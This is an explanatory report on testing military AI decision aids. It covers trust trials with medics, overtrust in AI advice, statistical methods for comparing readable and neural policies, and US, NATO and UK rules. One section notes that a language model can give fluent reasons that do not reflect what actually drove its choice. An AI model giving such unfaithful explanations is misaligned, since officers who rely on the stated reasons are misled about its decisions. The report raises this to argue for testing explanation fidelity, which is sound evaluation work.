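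In October 2025, DARPA and Dstl ran a trial of this idea with military medics at Colchester and Brize Norton. The participants included 16 Medical Regiment, according to ParaData, an archive of Britain's airborne forces. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, the researchers first measured each participant's priorities, using desktop scenarios followed by simulated mass-casualty scenes in virtual reality. They then used AI to imitate a lead medic whose priorities either matched or conflicted with the participant's. Participants reviewed this medic's decisions and judged whether they trusted the medic enough to delegate. They learned only afterwards that the medic was an AI.

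Dstl published this account in March 2026 without giving results or naming the type of AI. Earlier American work in the programme used language models. Slides on the website of MHSRS, the US military's health research symposium, report how 64 military medical participants rated their trust in aligned, misaligned and unadjusted decision-makers, and conclude that alignment predicts trust. Kitware, a company that built such decision-makers for DARPA, also reports higher trust ratings for its aligned system in *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, though it was assessing its own product.

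Willingness to delegate is different from understanding. Suppose a medic always treats the victim before the attacker when their injuries are equal. After watching the simulated medic do the same in six cases, he decides to delegate to it, although he doesn't know what it would do if the attacker's injuries were slightly worse. He then reads another system's rule, "treat whoever arrived first", and refuses to delegate because he disagrees with it, even though he understands it perfectly. The trial would favour the opaque system over the readable one, which is reasonable if the aim is to measure whom medics will trust.

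Dstl's account mentions no test of understanding, such as asking participants to predict decisions they had not seen. Hiding the AI separates people's reactions to its priorities from their attitudes to machines, but medics using it in service would know they were delegating to an AI. A close match can also be harmful, because a system that copies a medic's priorities will copy the medic's prejudices too.

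### Reasons written by a language model

Language models, which can give a fluent reason for any recommendation, are now entering military planning too. According to Henley, Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) in DASH 3, but warned that language models may not know military jargon and acronyms. A model can also get every fact right and still give a misleading reason for its choice. Suppose it recommends treating one casualty first and writes "because she is losing blood faster". The same network produced both the choice and the reason, and it may not put the faster bleeder first next time. Even if the model writes its reasons first and they influence its choice, they do not limit what it can choose. The fidelity of the stated reasons therefore needs testing, like that of any other explanation. Developers can steer a model's behaviour, but this changes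 the policy without making it readable. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), for example, uses triage scenarios to test alignment with attributes such as risk aversion.

### Trust and time

Officers' public comments on DASH have been mostly favourable. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, was sceptical at first but came to trust the tools because their output was a good starting point. Henley quotes her as calling some of it "about 80% solutions". Her trust grew from using the tools, and she did not mention knowing how they reached their answers. Such trust may be enough for a draft that a staff will rework, but it is a weaker basis for approving a plan in a hurry, particularly since planning algorithms in other recent Air Force tests made subtle errors, as Breaking Defense notes. Ohlund himself said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for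 operational use.

People may also trust advice that has no reasoning behind it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments in which participants identified targets in a simulation and then received random feedback from an AI. Their accuracy fell by about 20 per cent in both. The feedback followed no policy, so their willingness to change their answers could not have come from understanding one. They were more likely to change their first answer when it was wrong, which limited the loss of accuracy. They were also less willing to change an answer from civilian ally to enemy than from enemy to civilian ally, so people may resist bad advice more when it would lead them to harm someone.

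The time available for such resistance may shrink. Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commanded the unit that hosts DASH, told SIGNAL Media that a human will always make the final decision, but that there are many decisions available and they come "faster and faster". According to Henley's account of MASH, Colonel Teina Stallings-Lilly, who works on integrating space operations into the programme, said in 2026 that the department was moving beyond simple decision support to systems that work at machine speed. The second phase of In the Moment goes further and aims for delegation with the human "off the loop", as Kitware puts it.

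Elizabeth Frost, who led the Air Force laboratory's part in the July 2026 DASH, is more hopeful. Henley reports her saying that a well-designed team of people and machines can free some of an operator's mental capacity. Operators could use that capacity to check recommendations, but they could also take on more tasks, as the MASH captain's team did. Ohlund expects future experiments to include ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. An officer facing such a problem would need to know which goals the software had put first, which a validity score could not show.

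## How to test the trade-off for a particular system

No public military trial has compared a readable policy with an opaque one, so a defence ministry that wants to know how much performance a particular system would lose with a readable policy has to measure it. The ministry can do most of this in simulation, where engagements are easy to run. Officers' time is scarce, so they should try only the policies that perform well in simulation.

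### Choosing mission measures and weighting errors

An evaluator should start from outcomes a commander cares about, such as damage to defended sites, interceptors left and shots at friendly aircraft. The training reward is a poor substitute because developers often shape it to speed up learning. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a system may not correlate directly with its operational performance.

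Some errors matter far more than others, so each kind needs a weight. The table gives invented results for two air-defence policies over 1,000 recommendations each.

| Error | Weight | Neural policy | Readable policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wastes an interceptor | 1 | 60 | 90 |
| Lets a drone through | 2 | 20 | 30 |
| Lets a missile through | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Fires at a friendly aircraft | To be decided | 1 | 0 |

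The neural policy makes 96 errors and the readable one 140. Excluding the neural policy's shot at a friendly aircraft, their weighted error totals are 250 and 350. The readable policy is better only if that shot counts for more than 100 wasted interceptors. The evaluator should fix the shot's weight before seeing any results, because afterwards anyone could pick a weight that favours the system they prefer.

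The table also has too little data on the worst error, which is recommending fire at a friendly aircraft. If a policy never does this in 1,000 recommendations, its true rate of this error could still be as high as three per 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. The evaluator therefore needs many extra scenarios with friendly aircraft nearby, and should scale the results by how often such situations occur in practice.

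### Training both agents on equal terms

The two agents should differ only in the form of their policies. Developers should train both with the same observations, reward, opponents, curriculum, number of simulated engagements and number of tuning trials. If the tree receives time to arrival as an input, the network should receive it too. Several of the experiments described earlier broke one of these conditions. For example, the flat air-combat agent had no curriculum.

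Equal terms for comparing a readable policy with a neural network can be hard to define. A tree trained to copy a teacher depends on the teacher's training, so that training should count towards the tree's training budget. Copying works better than direct training on some tasks and worse on others, so an evaluator who wants the best readable policy should try both. The network should then get extra tuning trials, because the readable policy has had two attempts. For a hierarchy of named manoeuvres, a fair comparison would be with an unrestricted agent that starts with the same trained controllers and can adjust them.

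The evaluator can then plot each policy's mission score against its interpretability. Measures computed without people, such as size, are good enough to sort dozens of candidates. For the last few, the evaluator could give officers the printed policy and 20 situations, and count how often they correctly work out the policy's action within 30 seconds. Each training run should be a separate dot on the graph, because an average would hide the spread. A horizontal line can mark the lowest acceptable score, and the best candidate is the most readable policy that is clearly above it. The evaluator picked that candidate for scoring well, so some of its score is probably luck, and the next stage should use new engagements.

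### Why one agent is weak evidence about a training method

Developers who train the same network twice get two different agents. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists causes including random starting weights, random exploration and small differences in how graphics processors calculate. It calls a result from a single seed (the number that sets a program's random choices) "an anecdote".

Running more engagements does not solve this. Suppose a method's agents differ in their true success rates with a standard deviation σ_b, and single engagements vary with a standard deviation σ_w. With R training runs and E engagements per run, the standard error of the method's average is

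$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{R\,E}}$$

Suppose the standard deviation of success rates between agents, σ_b, is 8 percentage points. Suppose also that the standard deviation between one agent's engagements, σ_w, is 40 points, which is about right for a success rate of 80 per cent. Testing one agent in 10,000 engagements then gives a standard error of 8.0 points. Testing ten agents in 200 engagements each reduces it to 2.7 points, with a fifth as many engagements in total.

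The right evidence depends on what the ministry is buying. If it will use one fixed agent, it needs results from engagements by that agent. If the supplier will retrain the agent whenever the threat changes, the ministry is buying the training method, so it needs results from several training runs.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends summarising runs by the interquartile mean (IQM), which is the average of the middle half of the scores. If eight runs succeed in 12, 70, 76, 80, 84, 86, 88 and 90 per cent of engagements, the one failed run pulls the plain mean down to 73.25 per cent. The IQM drops the two lowest and two highest scores and averages the rest, giving 81.5 per cent. The IQM also needs fewer runs than the median to achieve a small uncertainty.

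For a military system, though, the IQM can hide the most important failure. Suppose the evaluator tests eight agents in four types of scenario and pools the 32 scores. If the readable agents lose every engagement in one type but do better in the others, the IQM discards all eight scores from that type. The evaluator should therefore also report each type of scenario separately, along with the worst run. The optimality gap is also useful. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) describes it as the proportion of scores below a chosen minimum. With a minimum of 75 per cent, two of the eight runs above fall short, so the gap is 25 per cent.

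To estimate how much the IQM might change with different training runs, Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap. For each task, a program draws as many scores as there were runs, putting each score back after drawing it, so some scores may appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the IQM of all the scores drawn and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95 per cent of these IQMs form the confidence interval.

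This works for benchmarks, where each task usually has its own agents. A military agent would face all four types of scenario, so the program should draw whole agents and keep each one's four scores together. Otherwise, the program would treat the four low scores of an agent that was bad at everything as independent, and the interval would be too narrow.

Agarwal and colleagues found that the intervals were also too narrow with only three runs. Three runs are unlikely to include a rare failure, and resampling cannot produce an outcome that never occurred in training. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends the bootstrap for most comparisons but notes that it generally needs more data than methods such as Student's t, which make stronger assumptions about how the scores vary.

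### A margin fixed in advance

Finding no significant difference between two policies doesn't show that they perform equally well. If a neural policy succeeds in 40 of 50 engagements and a readable one in 35, the difference is not statistically significant, yet the readable policy could be as much as 27 points worse. A non-inferiority test instead checks whether the data rule out a loss as large as a margin, δ. With n engagements per policy and observed success rates p̂_N for the neural policy and p̂_R for the readable one, the readable policy passes if

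$$\hat p_N - \hat p_R + 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_N(1-\hat p_N)+\hat p_R(1-\hat p_R)}{n}} < \delta$$

The left side is the largest loss that is still plausible. The factor 1.96 keeps the chance of passing a policy that is a full δ worse to about 2.5 per cent. The evaluator also wants a good chance, say 90 per cent, of passing a policy that deserves it. The number of engagements needed for each policy is then

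$$n = \frac{10.507\,\big[p_N(1-p_N)+p_R(1-p_R)\big]}{\big(\delta-(p_N-p_R)\big)^2}$$

where p_N and p_R are the true success rates. The constant is (1.960 + 1.282)², before rounding, and 1.282 is the value that corresponds to 90 per cent power. If both policies succeed 80 per cent of the time and the margin is 5 points, n is 10.507 × 0.32 / 0.0025, or about 1,345.

| Neural policy succeeds | Readable policy succeeds | Margin | Independent engagements per policy |
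|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 10 points | 337 |
| 80% | 80% | 5 points | 1,345 |
| 80% | 78% | 10 points | 545 |
| 80% | 78% | 5 points | 3,872 |

Halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of engagements needed. A small real loss in performance also makes the test much harder to pass, because the evaluator then has to distinguish a loss of 2 points from a loss of 5. An evaluator who plans for 1,345 engagements is assuming that readability does not reduce performance at all.

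All these tests are practical in simulation. If each engagement takes one computer a minute, 100 computers could finish the largest test in the table in less than an hour and a half. Running both policies through the same scenarios, with the same random events, can reduce the number of engagements needed. If their results differ in only 10 per cent of scenarios, 421 pairs of engagements are enough to test the 5-point margin, assuming the policies have equal success rates.

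The table applies only to two particular agents. To compare the methods that produced them, the evaluator has to use the number of training runs as the sample size. With the spread assumed above and 200 engagements per run, a 10-point margin takes about 16 runs of each method and a 5-point margin about 61. That many runs could be expensive for a full wargame, so a ministry might have to accept the wider margin.

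Testing many candidates also raises the chance that one passes by luck. If ten readable policies are all exactly 5 points worse, and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 22 per cent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests the Bonferroni correction, which here means dividing the permitted error rate by ten. It usually takes less work to choose one candidate from the graph and test only that one on fresh engagements.

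### Unfamiliar scenarios and an opponent that adapts

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which sets American policy on AI for national security, defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside intended operating conditions. To test this, the evaluator should keep whole types of scenario out of training, such as a new coastline, a failed radar or an enemy with different tactics. Changing only the starting positions is too easy a test. The performance loss from readability may differ in these scenarios, and could even become a gain if the network learned to exploit a quirk of its simulator. Han and colleagues' fighter agent won far less often after they removed one rule from its opponent.

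A real enemy would also adapt. Suppose a commander has one battery to cover two depots. Losing the northern depot counts as a loss of 10 points, and losing the southern one counts as 5. In training, the enemy attacks the north 80 per cent of the time, so the rule "always cover the north" loses an average of 1 point. The rule "cover the north two times in three, at random" loses an average of 3.3. But an enemy who learns the first rule will always attack the south, which raises that rule's loss to 5. The second rule still loses an average of 3.3 whatever the enemy does. Someone who tested the rules only against the original enemy would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

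Both rules are easy to read, so readability and predictability are different properties. An enemy who has seen enough of a neural policy's behaviour can exploit it just as easily if it always takes the same action in the same state. Still, a readable policy may be easier to exploit if its text leaks, and officers may be reluctant to follow advice that depends on chance.

The relevant measure is the policy's return against the opponent that hurts it most:

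$$J_{\text{worst}}(\pi) = \min_{\sigma \in \Sigma} J(\pi,\sigma)$$

Here σ is the opponent's policy and Σ is the set of policies available to it. The evaluator can estimate this by fixing the agent's policy and training a new opponent against it, with the same training budget whether the agent's policy is neural or readable. The estimate is optimistic because a better opponent might exist. A trained opponent also gains nothing from the rules being readable. To test whether people could exploit that readability, the evaluator could give experienced officers the printed policy and a few days to find a way to beat it.

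### Testing with officers

If a policy passes these tests, a trial should measure whether it helps officers decide. The trial should vary whether the policy is readable or neural, whether officers see an explanation, and whether they have, for example, ten seconds or two minutes to decide, which gives eight conditions. The explanation for a readable policy is its own rules, and for a neural policy it is the best post-hoc explanation available. The trial should also score officers and agents each working alone.

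Large samples are much harder to get here. If each officer made 20 independent decisions, 1,345 decisions would take 68 officers per policy. But a good officer tends to do well on most of his decisions, so they are not independent. Statisticians describe this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is zero if an officer's decisions are no more alike than those of different officers. With m decisions per officer, the number of decisions needed grows by a factor of

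$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With ρ at 0.1 and m at 20, the factor is 2.9, and each policy needs 196 officers. Collecting more decisions from each officer reduces that number, but even with unlimited decisions, testing the 5-point margin would require 135 officers per policy.

A crossed design, in which every officer uses both policies, recovers most of this loss. An officer's general skill affects his results with both, so it largely cancels out when the evaluator compares the two policies. The table assumes 80 per cent success with either policy.

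| Design | Officers in total, 5-point margin | Officers in total, 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| Separate groups, 20 decisions each | 392 | 98 |
| Separate groups, 40 decisions each | 330 | 84 |
| Every officer makes 20 decisions with each policy | 61 | 16 |
| The same, but the benefit of readability varies between officers | 103 | 26 |

The last row assumes that the true difference between the policies varies from officer to officer with a standard deviation of 10 points, which seems plausible given how differently people in the Overcooked experiments reacted to the same display. The smallest numbers in the table are slightly too low because the formula is less accurate for small groups. But even 16 officers is twice the number of participants in the Dutch landing-zone experiment.

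If each officer uses both policies, half should start with the readable policy and half with the neural one, because officers improve with practice. No officer should see the same scenario twice, so the test needs sets of equally hard scenarios. The sets also need to be large, because results from 20 scenarios may not apply to others, however many officers take part.

The same officer can't easily be tested both with and without explanations, because an officer who has read the tree will remember it when the display disappears. It is safer to show explanations to half the officers throughout and never to the other half, while everyone tries both policies under both time limits. With 40 decisions, each officer would make ten under each of the four combinations of policy and time limit. The trial could then show whether explanations help more with a readable policy, although detecting an extra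 benefit of a given size would take about four times as many officers as detecting an overall difference of that size between the policies.

The test will also include few mistakes by the agent. If the agent is right 90 per cent of the time, an officer who makes 40 decisions sees about four wrong recommendations, and 61 officers see about 244 in total. That may be enough to estimate how often officers catch errors, which matters most in the earlier model of team success. The organisers could plant more errors, but officers who noticed them would become more suspicious of the agent than they would be in service.

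### What official rules require

American policy calls for testing, traceable methods and trained people, but no public rule described here requires an agent's learned policy to have a readable form. The Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, call for "traceable" systems, which means that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and that its methods, data sources and documentation should be open to audit. A neural agent could meet that standard if its developers kept good records.

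NSPM-11, which President Trump signed in June 2026, requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. An officer could arguably do that by watching the results and rejecting bad recommendations, without knowing the agent's reasons. The memorandum does not mention interpretability, but it orders a classified annex and standard methods for testing AI, which are due for internal review by early October. Either could add requirements that outsiders cannot see.

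CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, explains that the Pentagon's instructions and manuals set requirements for testing, while its guidebooks describe how to meet them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets procedures for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers tests during development. Advice on explanations in a guidebook would therefore bind a supplier only if a contract or manual made it compulsory.

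Weapon systems with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions are subject to stricter rules under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as quoted in AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). It also requires an interface that trained operators can readily understand, but this requirement covers the display and operator training rather than the system's learned policy.

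Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that "appropriate levels" has no agreed definition, and that it is unclear how the directive applies to AI that proposes courses of action to commanders. A tool that recommends routes for transport aircraft is presumably outside it, while one that picks targets and passes them to a missile battery is much closer to a weapon. NSPM-11 ordered an update to the directive by early September 2026, but there seems to be no public report that the Pentagon has issued one.

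NATO and Britain use stronger words but do not specify the form of the policy. NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, adopted in 2021, include "explainability and traceability" and state that applications should be appropriately understandable. Under the principles that Britain's Ministry of Defence published in 2022, relevant people should appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and developers should design in ways to achieve this. A readable policy is one way to comply, and a neural policy with tested explanations and good training could be another.

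Principles also have limited force in practice. In 2021 the Pentagon issued a memo with six tenets for responsible AI. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reported on how ten AI projects had applied them. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), most had taken at least initial steps, but officials on four projects said their requirements were not aligned with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction.

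### Who should set the acceptable loss

None of these documents gives a figure for how much performance a commander may give up for readability. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on decisions made with AI but does not supply them, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Each programme therefore has to set its own limit.

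Statisticians can explain what a margin implies, but not whether it is acceptable. A 5-point margin means risking up to 50 more failures in every 1,000 engagements. That might be tolerable for a tool that plans supply flights and intolerable for one that defends an aircraft carrier. A supplier should not choose the margin, because one selling an opaque system benefits from a narrow margin that competing readable systems will fail, and one selling a readable system benefits from a wide margin.

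The commander who will answer for the system's use is the best person to set the margin. Nguyen and Horowitz observe in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that NSPM-11 places accountability for AI within the military chain of command instead of with outside regulators. But it also directs the armed forces to adopt AI faster, so a commander may be under pressure to accept whatever is available. An independent test office should therefore record the margin before the results come in. Military lawyers should set separate limits for errors that could be unlawful, such as firing on civilians, and good performance elsewhere should not excuse exceeding those limits.

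The commander needs one margin for the agent alone and another for the team. The agent's margin can be wider because it is meant to screen out hopeless candidates. If it is too narrow, the evaluator may reject a readable agent that would have helped officers make better decisions.

The evaluator should compare every later version of the readable policy with the best neural policy available at the time. If each version only had to come within 5 percentage points of the previous readable one, three successive losses of 4 points would lower the success rate from 80 to 68 per cent without any version failing the test.
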